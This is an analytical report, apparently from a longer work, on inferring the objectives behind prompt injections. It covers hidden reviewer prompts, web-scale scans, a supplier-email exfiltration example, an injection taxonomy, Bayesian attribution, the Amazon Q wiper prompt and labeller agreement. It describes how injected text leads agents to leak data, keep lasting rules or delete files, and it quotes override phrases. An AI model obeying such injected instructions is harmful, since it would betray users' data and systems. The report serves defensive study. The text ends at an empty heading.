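Some injections are only tests. Google's example of exfiltration is a page whose author, in Google's own view, was running an experiment. Google classified the page as "malicious" because of what the text requested. That is a reasonable way to sort requests, but the label also implies that the author meant harm, which contradicts Google's description of the page.

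Classifying by steps also inflates the count of attackers. Suppose one person obtains a system prompt, tries three jailbreaks based on it and then makes the assistant leak a file. A system that assigns a motive to each message would record five events with three motives. If another attacker tried to get the file in a single message, the system would record one event, although both wanted the same thing.

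### Copied wording

The person who posts an injection may not have written it, and may have a different motive from the person who did. *Hey, Neurips and ICML. Time to do some scraping of your submissions*, a post on the blog Statistical Modeling, Causal Inference, and Social Science, traces hidden review prompts to a Twitter post by Jonathan Lorraine in November 2024 and a paper by Rui Ye and others that December. Lorraine and Ye's team were investigating the weakness such prompts exploit to expose it. By the following summer, other researchers had put such prompts in their own papers. Someone who assumed that everyone using the method shared its inventors' motive would have mistaken those papers for security research.

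Seven of Lin's 18 papers contain the same two sentences, and the longer prompts are repeated too. Lin thinks this suggests that researchers passed the text around and that most did not devise their own deception. Help Net Security reports that Forcepoint's researchers saw shared templates on several websites and concluded that the people behind them were using organised tools. Each explanation may be right for its own cases. Repetition shows that the texts have a common source, but not whether the people who used them were working together or had the same motive.

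In an extreme example from Khodayari and colleagues' collection, one template, an order to return a fixed string indefinitely, occurs 1,023 times on 1,018 hosts. The collection also has 1,022 injections in a header called X-LLM, on 1,017 hosts. The counts are so close that these are probably the same injections, and shared software or a copied configuration may have put them there. If so, many of the sites' owners may not know about the text, and assigning a motive to each of them would count one person's decision about a thousand times.

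People also copy a method and change the request. *Poisoning the AI well*, from Go Make Things, takes the idea of a hidden order from Bailey and quotes his hope of making a model do something slow and expensive, but asks for a sea shanty instead of cabbages. Unit 42 classifies an order to include a recipe for flan as irrelevant output, so the sea shanty would probably go in that category too. Bailey's order counts as minor resource exhaustion. If more site owners asked for shanties instead, resource exhaustion would appear to decline and irrelevant output to rise, even though the owners' aims had not changed.

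An attacker could deliberately borrow wording. NeurIPS reviewers who know that the organisers planted prompts have a reason to overlook hidden text, so an author could add a request for praise and hope that reviewers mistake it for one of the organisers' prompts. Treating all hidden text in NeurIPS papers as the organisers' work would make this easier. The opposite rule, which treats hidden text as the authors' work, led Auer to blame innocent authors.

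### When a fixed rule is defensible

The most obvious advantage of fixed rules is speed. Nobody can read 1.2 billion web pages, and Khodayari and colleagues could check their candidates only because a program had found them first. Automation would work well on much of what they confirmed, since a few dozen templates account for nearly all of it. An analyst could study each template once and let software label the copies.

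Rules are also consistent. Two people who apply the same rule to the same text will record the same result, whatever they think of the author. Researchers can therefore compare periods, as Google did when it repeated its scan on several versions of the archive.

A consistent rule can measure a trend even if it makes many mistakes, provided that its error rate stays the same. Suppose a rule finds M₁ matches in one period and M₂ in the next, and that the shares g₁ and g₂ are genuine. The true number of cases has then changed by a factor of

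(g₂ × M₂) / (g₁ × M₁),

which equals the change in matches, M₂ / M₁, only if g₁ = g₂. If matches double from 1,000 to 2,000 while the genuine share falls from 43 to 21.5 per cent, there were 430 real cases in both periods. A burst of articles about prompt injection could reduce the genuine share in this way, and so could a conference that adds hidden prompts to every paper.

A rule can also miss a real increase. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) describes a study in which rewriting papers without changing their scientific content raised AI reviewers' scores by an average of 0.45 points. Authors can therefore influence these reviewers without hidden text. If they switch to rewriting, a count of hidden prompts will fall while attempts to influence reviews continue.

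ICML's 2026 check on its reviewers is a good example of a defensible rule. The organisers inferred from two planted phrases that a reviewer had used a language model. They could rely on this inference because they had written the hidden instruction themselves and chosen the phrases at random. Agarwal and colleagues calculate that the chance of wrongly flagging even one review by the reviewers concerned was one in 10,000. A person also inspected every flagged review to make sure the reviewer wasn't just pointing out the hidden instruction, which would be a false match like those that tutorials cause in web scans.

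The organisers concluded only that the reviewers had used a language model after agreeing not to. They did not claim to know the reviewers' intentions or judge the quality of the reviews. They also did not treat the absence of the phrases as proof of innocence. Most models followed the instruction more than 80 per cent of the time in tests, but reviewers could remove the instruction or edit the model's answer, and the trap was publicly known for almost the whole review period.

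Analysts can't make a similar calculation for a rule that infers an author's motive from hidden text, because they don't control who hides text or why. They can still automate the first label if it describes the method and lists several possible objectives. For a paper with invisible text, the label might read "hidden instruction to reviewers" and list three possible objectives: to win a favourable review, to catch reviewers who use AI, or to test whether the method works. Software could apply this label consistently to thousands of papers. A reviewer who saw it would have a reason to check other papers for the same text before rejecting the first one.

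An analyst could likewise label Bailey's order "instruction to produce excessive output" and list raising costs, stopping the system and keeping scrapers away as possible motives. They would leave the motive blank until there was evidence, such as Bailey's own explanation.

Assuming a single motive does little harm if it only decides which alerts an analyst reads first, since the analyst can correct the mistake on opening the case. The assumption is much harder to justify as the basis for rejecting a paper, blocking a website or publishing a figure for the growth of malicious attacks, because other people may act on the mistake before anyone notices it.

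## How do analysts infer an objective from context?

After recording what an injection requests and how it works, an analyst can start to infer its objective. Most of the useful evidence comes from outside the wording: which system the injection's author expected to read the text, who could have put the text where it was found, where any stolen data would go, and whether the same text has appeared elsewhere.

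### Working outwards from the request

The first step is to write down the request without the reasons given for it. Chang and colleagues wrote instructions for doing this. They are meant for a language model that labels attacks, but a person can follow them too. The annotator removes anything that only repeats or imitates the user's own task, then picks out the main thing the attacker wants done and sets aside the deception that supports it, such as cover stories and invented confirmations.

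Suppose a longer version of the supplier's message contained instructions for the assistant to summarise the delivery dates, forward the thread to satisfy an audit, and report that no further action was needed. The employee wanted the summary anyway, the audit is a cover story, and the reassurance discourages the employee from checking. An analyst would therefore infer the attacker's objective from the instruction to forward the thread.

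The analyst then works out which system the injection was written for. Khodayari and colleagues labelled objectives and target systems together because they often could not separate the two. In their collection, attempts to protect content mostly targeted crawlers and scrapers, and attempts to promote a product or source mostly targeted search systems. Attempts to steal data mainly targeted customer-support agents, which may have access to user data and internal software.

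Analysts can also learn from a mismatch between an injected instruction and the system that reads it. An instruction to delete a database is dangerous if an agent with database access reads it, but it can't affect a crawler that only copies text. An analyst who finds such an instruction on a page that only crawlers visit has some reason to suspect a prank, or an author who misunderstood the target.

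A system's access includes the programs that handle its output. In one attack that Chang and colleagues describe, text in a spreadsheet cell made a command-line assistant print customer data inside a control sequence for the terminal window. The macOS Terminal then acted on the sequence and sent the data out in an internet address lookup. An analyst who had checked only the assistant's tools would have ruled out theft too early.

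The location of an injection narrows the list of possible authors. Normally only someone who controls a web server or its software can add an HTTP header, but anyone with an account may be able to leave a comment. For the supplier's message, the mail server's records may show whether it came from the supplier's real account or from a forged address. If the account was real, the author could be someone at the supplier or an intruder who took over the mailbox.

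Asking who would gain from an attack is less reliable, because people often stand to gain from things they had no part in. It is more useful once the analyst knows who had the opportunity to carry it out.

When analysts suspect theft, the data's destination is often the best clue, because a thief has to send the data somewhere they can read it. Analysts can look up when the domain was registered and whether it has appeared in earlier attacks. Some destinations reveal much less. In one attack on an agent connected to GitHub, a code-sharing site, a planted bug report made the agent copy information from private repositories into a public one. Anyone could have read it there, so the destination did not identify who wanted it.

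The condition that triggers an injected instruction can show what interests the attacker. Chang and colleagues give the example of an instruction to send an invoice to an outsider only if the user asks to pay it. The attacker probably cares about payments. A defender who tests the document by asking for a summary won't trigger the instruction. The spreadsheet attack acted when the user asked about a customer called Johann. The researcher Johann Rehberger published that attack, so the name suggests it was a demonstration.

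An attacker who tells an agent to save a rule for future use, such as sending out a copy of every invoice, apparently expects to benefit more than once. A single invoice would be enough to test whether the agent obeys, though a researcher studying agents' memory would need the lasting rule. Analysts can also look at whether the attacker lets the user's own task finish. If the user asked the agent to send a report to a supervisor, an injection that sends it to both the supervisor and the attacker is harder to notice than one that sends it only to the attacker. Concealment fits theft better than a prank or protest, whose author usually wants somebody to notice.

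Related samples help the analyst separate an author's own choices from copied text. Khodayari and colleagues found 998 injections on 12 hosts that followed one template, an order to write an editorial about some topic. The template's fixed words reveal little about the person who posted any one copy, but the topic might reveal more. For the supplier's message, the analyst can search the company's mail for the same outside address or the same sentence. The analyst will often find no match, since 144 of the 363 web templates occurred only once.

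Finally, the analyst records what happened separately from what the attacker wanted. If the assistant forwards the thread and then crashes before finishing the summary, the crash doesn't show that the attacker wanted to disrupt the employee's work. A failed attack is not evidence of a harmless objective either, unless something suggests that the attacker expected it to fail.

### Nine labels and the information they require

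Chang and colleagues turn many of these questions into a classification with nine dimensions, each with two possible labels. It covers only indirect injections and classifies the injected text together with the user's task and the system that reads the text.

| Dimension | The two labels | What the analyst needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| Source label | Untrusted or trusted source | The system's policy on which sources to trust |
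| Fragmentation | One payload or several | The injected text, including any other parts |
| Presentation visibility | Visible or hidden | The text, and whether its carrier can hide content from the user |
| Instruction interpretability | Readable as it stands, or only after decoding or translation | The text, and the reviewer's languages and technical background |
| Conditionality | Unconditional or conditional | The text |
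| Agent state modification | No lasting change to the agent, or a lasting one | The text, and what the agent keeps between tasks |
| Topic relation | Off-topic or on-topic | The text and the user's task |
| Intended effect | Changes the agent's actions, or only their content | The text, the user's task and the available tools |
| Original-task completion | Disrupts or preserves the user's task | The text and the user's task |

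An analyst who has only the injected text can determine its fragmentation and conditionality, and can judge its interpretability for a reviewer with a stated background. For the other six dimensions, the analyst needs facts about the user or the system. Sometimes one fact is enough. For example, if an agent keeps nothing between tasks, no injection can make a lasting change to it.

The user's task can determine whether there is an attack at all. In an example from Chang and colleagues, an instruction to send the completed report is content for one user but a command for another. The sender can matter as much. Chang and colleagues also imagine an email asking for details of a company's planned stock market flotation, which may be a legitimate request from a colleague but an injection from anyone else. Even a trusted sender's message may be an attack, because insiders can attack too and a trusted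 source has no authority to go beyond the user's task.

The label for the supplier's message depends on what the employee asked the assistant to do. When the employee asks for a summary, the order to forward the thread adds an action that nobody authorised, so it counts as changing the agent's actions. If the employee had instead asked the assistant to forward the thread to the company's accountant, the same order would replace one recipient with another, and Chang and colleagues would classify it as changing only the content of an authorised action. In that case, a defender who checked only which tools the assistant used would see the expected call to the mail tool.

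None of the nine dimensions records the attacker's objective, so an analyst has to infer it by combining them with other evidence. Even "intended effect" only distinguishes between changing what the agent does and changing the details, so theft and fraud can have the same label. Chang and colleagues chose dimensions that affect which defences work. They built 512 versions of one email attack, one for each combination of labels. In the basic version, the injected text tells the assistant to abandon a summary and send a salary spreadsheet to an outsider. In a variant, the text is in an attachment's metadata, and it tells the assistant to save a rule for a later session while letting it finish the summary. The variant suggests a more patient attacker, but it doesn't show what that attacker would do with the information.

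### How Google classified intent across the web

An analyst can investigate one email in this way, but Google had billions of pages to sort. Google's *AI threats in the wild* (2026), published in April, describes a scan of Common Crawl in three stages:

1. A program searched for common signs of injection, such as "ignore … instructions" and "if you are an AI".
2. Gemini, Google's language model, classified the intent of each suspicious passage and judged whether it belonged to the document's narrative or looked out of place.
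3. People reviewed the results.

The second stage uses some context to help remove false matches from the phrase search, since a quoted attack makes sense in a tutorial and looks odd in the footer of an online shop. But Google had no particular user's task to consult, and could not tell which AI systems would visit a page or what tools they would have. It could therefore classify only what an author seemed to want from AI readers in general, which is less precise than the judgement an analyst can make about a known email assistant.

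Most of what Google found fell into six classes.

| Class | Example |
|---|---|
| Harmless prank | Hidden text that changes an assistant's tone |
| Helpful guidance | A request to add relevant context to a summary |
| Search engine optimisation | An instruction to promote one business over others |
| Deterring AI agents | An instruction not to crawl the site |
| Malicious: exfiltration | An attempt to steal data, apparently as an experiment |
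| Malicious: destruction | Commands to delete every file on the user's machine |

"Helpful guidance" is the category that depends most on facts outside the injection. Google considers its example benign because the author adds context for readers and doesn't try to prevent a summary. It notes that the same kind of instruction would be malicious if it added misinformation or sent readers to another site. A classifier can detect that an instruction adds a claim, but someone has to check whether the claim is true.

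Few pages used the effective data-theft prompts that researchers had published in 2025, so Google also inferred that attackers had not yet put that research to use on a large scale. That inference is reasonable for public web pages, but Common Crawl omits most social media, because it skips sites that require a login or forbid crawlers, and it contains no private email.

Google published no counts for the 32 per cent rise in its malicious category, so the increase could be from 100 cases to 132 or from 1,000 to 1,320. Each monthly snapshot of the archive has between two and three billion pages, and Google does not say whether it adjusted for differences in snapshot size. If the later snapshot was much larger, some of the increase could have come from the extra pages. Google interprets the rise as growing interest in these attacks.

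### Methods for comparing explanations

Intelligence and security analysts had to infer objectives from context long before language models. The Diamond Model, which Sergio Caltagirone, Andrew Pendergast and Christopher Betz introduced in 2013, organises evidence about an intrusion. In each event, an adversary uses a capability over some infrastructure against a victim. These four elements are the corners of the diamond, and an analyst who knows one uses it to look for the others.

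In the supplier case, the victim is the company whose assistant read the message, and the capability is the injected text. The infrastructure includes the account that sent the message and the outside address. The adversary is unknown, so the analyst might look up the owner of the outside domain or find other companies that received mail from the same account. The model also distinguishes the person who carries out an attack from the person who benefits, who may have hired the attacker.

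Prompt injection makes the infrastructure corner of the Diamond Model harder to use. In EchoLeak, part of the infrastructure was Microsoft's Teams service, which thousands of unrelated people also used, so tracing it would not have led to an attacker. An analyst can use the model to decide where to look, but it doesn't determine whether the objective was theft or a test.

Richards Heuer, who worked at the CIA, developed an eight-step method for choosing among possible explanations, called *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses* (ACH). The analyst lists the explanations and the evidence, then marks in a table whether each piece of evidence is consistent with each explanation. After refining the table, the analyst tries to disprove explanations and checks how far the result depends on a few pieces of evidence. The analyst then reports how likely each explanation is and notes what future evidence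 would change the conclusion.

The table helps analysts spot evidence that fits every possible objective and so can't help them choose between them. For example, an order to ignore previous instructions is consistent with theft, a test or a prank, while an entry in the company's register of security tests fits well only with a test.

Experiments offer little support for Heuer's claim that analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) is a "surprisingly effective, proven process". *Critical review of the Analysis of Competing Hypotheses technique* (2024) found seven articles describing six experiments. The results indicated that ACH as a whole did little or nothing to improve the quality of judgements and might even reduce it, although some parts of the method might help.

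Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018), in *Boosting intelligence analysts’ judgment accuracy*, asked fifty intelligence analysts from the same cohort to judge the probability of several hypotheses. Some had just learned analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH), and the others were untrained. The analysts who used ACH gave less coherent and marginally less accurate probabilities. Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis*, examined how the same analysts had used the information and found a possible reason. Those who used ACH were less likely to take account of relevant base rates, which are the frequencies of each explanation before any evidence about the particular case.

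Base rates matter a great deal in judging an injection. If a company tests its own assistant every week and has never had a real attack, a strange email there is more likely to be a test than the same email at a company that never runs tests. An ACH table has no natural place for base rates. The table also leads analysts to judge each item of evidence separately, so they can easily miss that two items come from the same source.

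These experiments did not involve prompt injections, and ACH has uses besides improving accuracy. Heuer recommends it for controversial questions when analysts want to leave a record of what they considered. A security team could keep the table as a record without relying on it to produce the answer.

### The supplier's message in numbers

Bayesian updating gives base rates a definite place in the calculation. It starts with a probability for each explanation, called the prior, and revises it according to how well the explanation predicted the evidence. For an explanation H and a piece of evidence E,

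P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E),

where P(H) is the prior, P(E | H) is the probability of seeing the evidence if the explanation is true, and P(E) is the probability of seeing it at all. To find P(E), the analyst multiplies P(E | H) by P(H) for every explanation and adds up the results.

Suppose the analyst considers three explanations for the supplier's message. In a theft, the author wants the thread. In an authorised test, the company has given somebody permission to find out whether the assistant obeys. In a prank, the author wants to make the assistant misbehave for fun. The analyst uses the company's past cases and the request itself to set starting probabilities of 60 per cent for theft, 30 per cent for a test and 10 per cent for a prank. The numbers in this example are invented.

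The first new evidence is that somebody registered the outside domain a week ago, with a name that closely resembles the supplier's. The analyst estimates the chance of finding such a domain at 30 per cent in a theft, 10 per cent in a test (since testers imitate thieves) and 2 per cent in a prank. The probability of the evidence is

0.60 × 0.30 + 0.30 × 0.10 + 0.10 × 0.02 = 0.212,

and theft accounts for 0.18 of it. The probability of theft therefore rises to 0.18 / 0.212, or about 85 per cent.

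The analyst then learns that five colleagues received the same message, with a different code in each copy's outside address. A tester would want such codes to record whose assistant followed the instructions, though a thief might also use them, less often. Finally, the analyst checks the company's register of security tests.

| Evidence | Chance in a theft | Chance in a test | Chance in a prank | Theft / test / prank afterwards |
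|---|---|---|---|---|
| The request and past cases | – | – | – | 60% / 30% / 10% |
| A new domain that resembles the supplier's | 30% | 10% | 2% | 85% / 14% / 1% |
| Five more copies with different codes | 10% | 40% | 2% | 60% / 40% / under 1% |
| If the register lists the domain | 0.1% | 90% | 0.1% | under 1% / over 99% / under 1% |
| If the register doesn't list it | 99.9% | 10% | 99.9% | 94% / 6% / under 1% |

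The last two rows are alternatives. Checking the register is more useful than the first two pieces of evidence combined, and it doesn't depend on the message's wording.

The starting estimates matter while the evidence is mixed. At a company that runs tests often, a second analyst might begin with 30 per cent for theft and 60 per cent for a test. After considering the domain and the six copies, this analyst would put theft at 27 per cent and a test at 73 per cent, reversing the first analyst's ranking. If the domain then appeared in the register, both analysts would be almost certain that the message was a test. If it didn't, both would consider theft the most likely explanation, though the second would be less confident, at 79 per cent.

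The calculation can go badly wrong if the analyst counts one fact several times. The domain is three times as likely in a theft as in a test. An analyst who applied that factor to each of the six messages would multiply the odds of theft over a test by 3⁶, or 729, even though someone registered the domain only once. Each estimate has to take into account the evidence the analyst has already used.

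The list of explanations can also be too short. The three in the table leave out a researcher who tests the assistant without permission, and an explanation that starts at zero probability stays there whatever the evidence. An analyst can reserve some probability for "something else" and return to it if none of the named explanations fits the evidence well.

A result such as 94 per cent is only as reliable as the estimates behind it. The exercise may be most useful for showing which estimate the conclusion depends on. Here, that is the chance that an authorised test would be missing from the register, which the company could find out by checking its past tests.

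### The Amazon Q extension

In July 2025, someone planted a destructive prompt in an extension that adds Amazon Q, a coding assistant, to the code editor Visual Studio Code, and then reportedly claimed it was a protest. AWS, Amazon's cloud division, said in *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) that an access token in its build system had overly broad permissions. The attacker used the token to add code to the extension's public repository, and AWS's release process automatically included that code in version 1.84.0.

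404 Media's *Hacker Plants Computer 'Wiping' Commands in Amazon's AI Coding Agent*, which broke the story, quotes a prompt that explicitly told the agent, Amazon Q, to "clean a system to a near-factory state" and delete files and cloud resources. The target suited that request because the Q extension ran on developers' own computers, and many developers have access to their employers' cloud accounts. The planted code started Q with settings that trusted all its tools and did not wait for the user's approval, according to Zenity's *Reconstructing a timeline for Amazon Q prompt infection*, an analysis of public GitHub records by a company that sells security for AI agents.

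The attack did much less than the prompt requested. AWS reports that a syntax error prevented the malicious code from changing any services or customer environments. The public vulnerability record, *CVE-2025-8217* (2025), adds that the injected code ran when the extension started, but the error made its call to the Q tool fail, so the incident is not evidence of whether Q would have obeyed the prompt.

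The person who claimed responsibility told 404 Media that they wanted to expose Amazon's "security theater", according to SC Media's *Amazon Q extension for VS Code reportedly injected with ‘wiper’ prompt* (2025). They said they had deliberately made the wiper defective, as a warning, to see whether the company would publicly admit to poor security. Fortune (2025) and McLaughlin, a reporter at The Information, later repeated the claim. An analyst should count these reports as one source because they all rely on what one person told 404 Media.

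| Layer | Finding | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Request | Delete files and cloud resources | The prompt, as 404 Media quotes it |
| Objective | Either to delete data or to embarrass Amazon with a wiper that would fail | Inference |
| Claimed motive | To expose bad security and see whether Amazon would admit it | The hacker's statement to 404 Media |
| Effect | Users received the code, but its call to Q failed | AWS and CVE-2025-8217 |

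Zenity's timeline gives some context for the claim. On the morning of 13 July, a GitHub user complained in the extension's repository that Q was "deceptive", then posted a second, more vulgar complaint. About twelve hours later, the same account added the prompt, with a note that included the words "Shut it down". Twenty minutes after that, it added code to fetch the prompt during the build. AWS released version 1.84.0 on 17 July, and the account posted another complaint about coding agents four days later.

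These posts support a grievance as the motive, but they are much weaker evidence of the objective. An angry person might want to damage Amazon by destroying users' data, or might want only to humiliate the company. The code to fetch the prompt worked only in production builds, which Zenity interprets as a way to avoid detection in tests. This fits either objective, because an attacker would need to get the prompt past the tests whether they wanted to delete data or to show that Amazon would release the prompt.

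Parts of the hacker's story are doubtful. The hacker claimed to have submitted an ordinary proposal for a code change and to have received administrator credentials "on a silver platter". SC Media dates the proposal to 13 July, while Zenity refers to a claim about late June and found no activity by the hacker's account in the repository that month. The hacker might have used another account. But the attacker exploited a weakness in the build system to read the token from memory, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that the credentials were handed over. An analyst therefore has reason to be cautious about the rest of the statement, although the hacker could have exaggerated the method and still been honest about the motive.

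The syntax error is the best evidence for a deliberate warning. If an analyst starts with even odds that the wiper was meant to work or meant to fail, and assumes that every deliberately defective wiper would fail and one in five of the others would fail by mistake, the failure makes the odds of a warning five to one, a probability of 83 per cent. The odds could easily be lower, because code that ran only in a production build would have been hard to test in advance. If half of such attempts would fail by accident, the odds are two to one, a probability of 67 per cent.

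The hacker's claim that the wiper was meant to fail is weak evidence of intent. It appeared on 23 July, four days after AWS released a corrected version, and someone whose wiper had failed by accident would have had good reason to say the failure was deliberate. AWS attributes the failure to a syntax error but takes no position on whether the attacker intended the error.

Even if the claim is true, this was not an authorised test. Last Week in AWS, a commentary site, objects that the hacker had administrator access and put a destructive prompt into a product Amazon was shipping to customers, which is very different from a controlled security exercise. Users were also safe only if the hacker was right that the code would fail on every machine.

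A message or draft from before 17 July that mentioned the deliberate error would be much better evidence of the hacker's objective, because someone who expected the wiper to work would have had no reason to write it.

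## How reliable are the labels?

Two analysts of the Amazon Q case could agree that the hacker meant the wiper to fail and both be wrong. Researchers can measure agreement between labellers by asking two people to label the same texts, but to measure accuracy they also need to know what the attacker wanted.

When two labellers give different answers to a yes-or-no question, one of them is wrong. If they disagree on 8 texts out of 100, they have made at least 8 errors between them, an average of at least 4 each. Agreement on all 100 would not prove that the labels are correct, because both labellers could have made the same mistakes.

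Agreement between labellers is better evidence that labels are correct when they describe an attack's construction than when they describe the attacker's objective. Labellers can check the text for features such as a fake "System:" label, and once they accept a scheme's rules, there is little else to get right. The objective is a fact about the attacker, whom they have usually never met, so they can agree on it and still be wrong.

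### Two ways to measure agreement

Suppose two analysts read the same 100 injections and mark the ones they think are attempts at data theft. Each marks 10, but they have only 6 in common.

| | Second analyst: theft | Second analyst: not theft |
|---|---|---|
| First analyst: theft | 6 | 4 |
| First analyst: not theft | 4 | 86 |

The analysts agree on 92 texts, which sounds impressive, but 86 of those are texts that neither marked. The F1 score ignores these. It treats one labeller as the reference and combines precision (the share of the other labeller's marks that the reference confirms) with recall (the share of the reference's marks that the other labeller found):

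F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Precision and recall are both 6/10 here, so F1 is 0.6. When each text can have several labels, micro-F1 pools all the decisions before calculating the score.

Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement by chance. Two analysts who each marked 10 per cent of the texts at random would both mark a text 1 per cent of the time and both leave it unmarked 81 per cent of the time, so they would agree on 82 per cent. Kappa is the share of the remaining distance to perfect agreement that they actually covered:

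κ = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected) = (0.92 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.56.

A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. If each analyst had marked 50 texts and they had still agreed on 92, kappa would have been 0.84. The same raw agreement gives a lower kappa when the label is rare, as theft is in most collections of injections.

F1 has the opposite weakness, since it can overstate labellers' reliability when a label is very common. If 98 per cent of texts deserve a label, someone who applies it to every text without reading any has an F1 of 0.99 and a kappa of 0.

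### How well the construction labels hold up

Damianakis and Psounis used a language model, Claude Opus 5.5, to label the 8,663 templates in their comparison of benchmarks with the email contest. The model labelled one template at a time and quoted the words that supported each label. More than 99.5 per cent of the quotations appear word for word in the templates, so a reader who doubts a label can check the quoted evidence.

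One of the two authors then labelled 300 of the templates without seeing the model's labels or where each template came from. The researchers also ran the model twice on a separate set of 64 templates to see whether it gave the same labels both times.

| Measure | Six classes | 34 techniques |
|---|---|---|
| Model and author: micro-F1 | 0.97 | 0.92 |
| Model and author: Krippendorff's alpha | 0.89 | 0.70 |
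| Model and author: templates with identical sets of labels | 87% | 56% |
| Two runs of the model: micro-F1 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| Two runs of the model: templates with identical sets of labels | 94% | 83% |

Kappa was 0.95 across all 1,800 yes-or-no decisions about classes. Krippendorff's alpha also corrects for chance, and the version used here counts partly overlapping sets of labels as partial agreement.

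The class labels are good by any of these measures. Instruction manipulation applies to nearly every template, which could have inflated the micro-F1, but the published counts imply that the score would still be about 0.96 without it. The technique labels are weaker. A template typically has about three techniques, and one extra or missing technique makes two sets differ. Damianakis and Psounis advise anyone who relies on a single technique to allow for this noise.

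The model also erred mostly by adding classes. By the same counts, it disagreed with the author on 42 class decisions, and in 33 of them it had added a class that the author left out. Obfuscation and social engineering account for 24 of the 33. Damianakis and Psounis used the author's labels to correct the percentages for the whole collection, which lowered social engineering in the contest from 67 to 59 per cent and obfuscation from 69 to 63 per cent. Both remain far more common in the contest than in the benchmarks.

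The main weakness of this check is that the only human labeller helped to write the rules, and the model worked from the same definitions. The scores show that the model applies the scheme much as this labeller does, but not that two security analysts who had no part in designing it would agree with each other. Damianakis and Psounis accept that they can't measure that agreement with one labeller. They also haven't tried other model families as labellers.

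### Can a computer find the same groups without the labels?

If construction labels describe something real in the wording, a program that has never seen the labels might sort the texts in a similar way. Damianakis and Psounis tested this on their 4,663 benchmark templates, with the attacker's request replaced by a placeholder. An encoder model turned each template into a long list of numbers, giving similar texts similar lists. A standard clustering method then divided the templates into 33 groups, the same as the number of techniques that occur in them.

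The researchers compared the groups with the labels by adjusted mutual information. This measures how much knowing a text's group reveals about its labels, and corrects for chance much as kappa does, so 0 is the level expected from random groups and 1 is a perfect match. The encoder scored 0.363 without an instruction and 0.514 when told to "Represent the rhetorical strategy of this text, not its topic or task." The higher score means that a good deal of the construction can be recovered from the text alone, though not that 51 per cent of the groups were correct.

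The result depends heavily on where the templates came from. Sorting them by benchmark, with no encoder, scores 0.40, better than the ordinary encoder. One benchmark, ASB, supplies 2,000 of the templates by combining five wordings with 400 tool names. Without ASB, the instructed encoder averages 0.37, the ordinary one 0.33, and sorting by benchmark 0.32, so the instruction's advantage nearly disappears.

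The instructed encoder put two templates from the same benchmark in the same group 48 per cent of the time if they had identical techniques and 9 per cent of the time if they didn't. For templates from different benchmarks, the figure was 0.2 per cent whether or not their techniques matched. The encoder could distinguish constructions within a benchmark, but it did not recognise the same construction in another writer's style, as an analyst would need it to for an attack from a stranger.

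The test therefore gives the construction labels some independent support, though less than the rise from 0.363 to 0.514 suggests. It provides no evidence about the labels for objectives, because the researchers had removed the requests.

### Less is known about the objective labels

Khodayari and colleagues split the labelling of attackers' objectives on the open web between two researchers, then cross-checked 200 random samples from each researcher's share. They settled disagreements by discussion and re-examined ambiguous cases until they agreed. They do not report how often the researchers disagreed or give an agreement coefficient such as kappa.

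Discussion may well have improved the final labels, but readers can't tell which categories the researchers agreed on at once and which they argued over. The sample of 400 was large enough to give a useful estimate of how often they disagreed. If they had disagreed on 40, for example, the rate would have been 10 per cent, give or take about 3 points. Even that rate could have made the labels look more reliable than they were if the samples were individual injections. Copies of one template, the order to return random numbers, make up 23 per cent of the collection, so about 90 of the 400 checks would have tested the same decision.

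A mistake can also spread. Because the researchers labelled similar texts in groups, one wrong judgement about a group affects every text in it.

The fallback category, "generic content override", is a strength because it spared the researchers from guessing at the purpose of 2,632 injections. Guessing would have made the other categories look better supported than they were. But deciding that a purpose is unclear also takes judgement, and two people can disagree about the same injection.

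In the same study, a small language model proposed 951 technique labels for the templates, and Khodayari and colleagues confirmed 812 of them, or 85 per cent. The model did worst on jailbreak framing, where they confirmed only 185 of 289 labels. It may have mislabelled orders to ignore earlier instructions as attempts to remove the AI system's restrictions. These figures measure precision, not recall, because the researchers describe reviewing the labels the model assigned but not searching for ones it missed.

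### When the label depends on context

Chang and colleagues tested how well four language models label an attack's intended effects. They used 1,049 pairs of a user's task and an injected instruction, of which 949 came from AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, banking, travel and messaging tasks. They scored the models against their own human labels but do not report how often two people agreed on those labels, so a score measures how closely a model followed the researchers' interpretation.

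The results differ by dimension:

- All four models' results matched the human labels completely on fragmentation and interpretability, but only because fixed rules assigned those labels without asking a model.
- The models differed most on whether the injection concerned the same topic as the user's task, and whether it was supposed to let that task finish. Three newer models, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6-Terra and GPT-5.6-Luna, generally did better than GPT-5.4-mini, especially on the banking tasks.
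- Labels for intended effect depended on which actions a model thought the user had authorised, and on how the system described its tools.
- On five attacks designed to lie dormant in an agent's memory, all four models recognised the lasting change to the agent, but their results varied on whether the attack was conditional.
- The researchers did not test source trust, because their pipeline had no means of assessing which sources a system trusts.

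This fits the idea that agreement is lower on labels that depend on context, since judging either topic or task completion requires knowing the user's task. But it isn't a clean test, because rules settled two of the three labels that depend mainly on the text, and the third, conditionality, also caused disagreements.

Four disagreements that Chang and colleagues publish show what was at stake.

| User's task | Injected instruction | Human label | Model's label |
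|---|---|---|---|
| Pay a bill | Make a transfer that names the music service the user subscribes to | Off-topic | On-topic |
| Pay a bill | Send as much money as possible to another account | Changes the agent's actions | Changes only their content |
| List the guests at an event | Forward the text of somebody's email | Preserves the task | Disrupts the task |
| Find another medical appointment | Cancel the appointment if a sum comes to −1, then work out 0 − 1 | Unconditional | Conditional |

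The third looks like a plain error, because the injected text never tells the agent to stop listing guests. The others depend on labeling conventions. In the second, the agent might have to look up the balance before sending the maximum amount, which would be an extra action, though Chang and colleagues offer this only as a possible explanation for their label. In the last, they count a condition only if its outcome is still open, and they acknowledge that the model would be right under a different convention.

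Clearer labeling rules would remove many such disagreements without anyone learning more about attackers. For example, Chang and colleagues treat booking a hotel and booking a flight as different topics, while a travel company might prefer to combine them. Each could label consistently and still publish different figures.

Automatic labelling is cheap. GPT-5.6-Luna labelled all 1,049 cases for an estimated $0.91, compared with $25.95 for GPT-5.5, and was about as accurate as the more expensive GPT-5.6-Terra on most of the tests. A company could afford to run several models and have a person check only the cases where they disagree. This would catch some errors, but not those that all the models make.

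### Where known objectives come from

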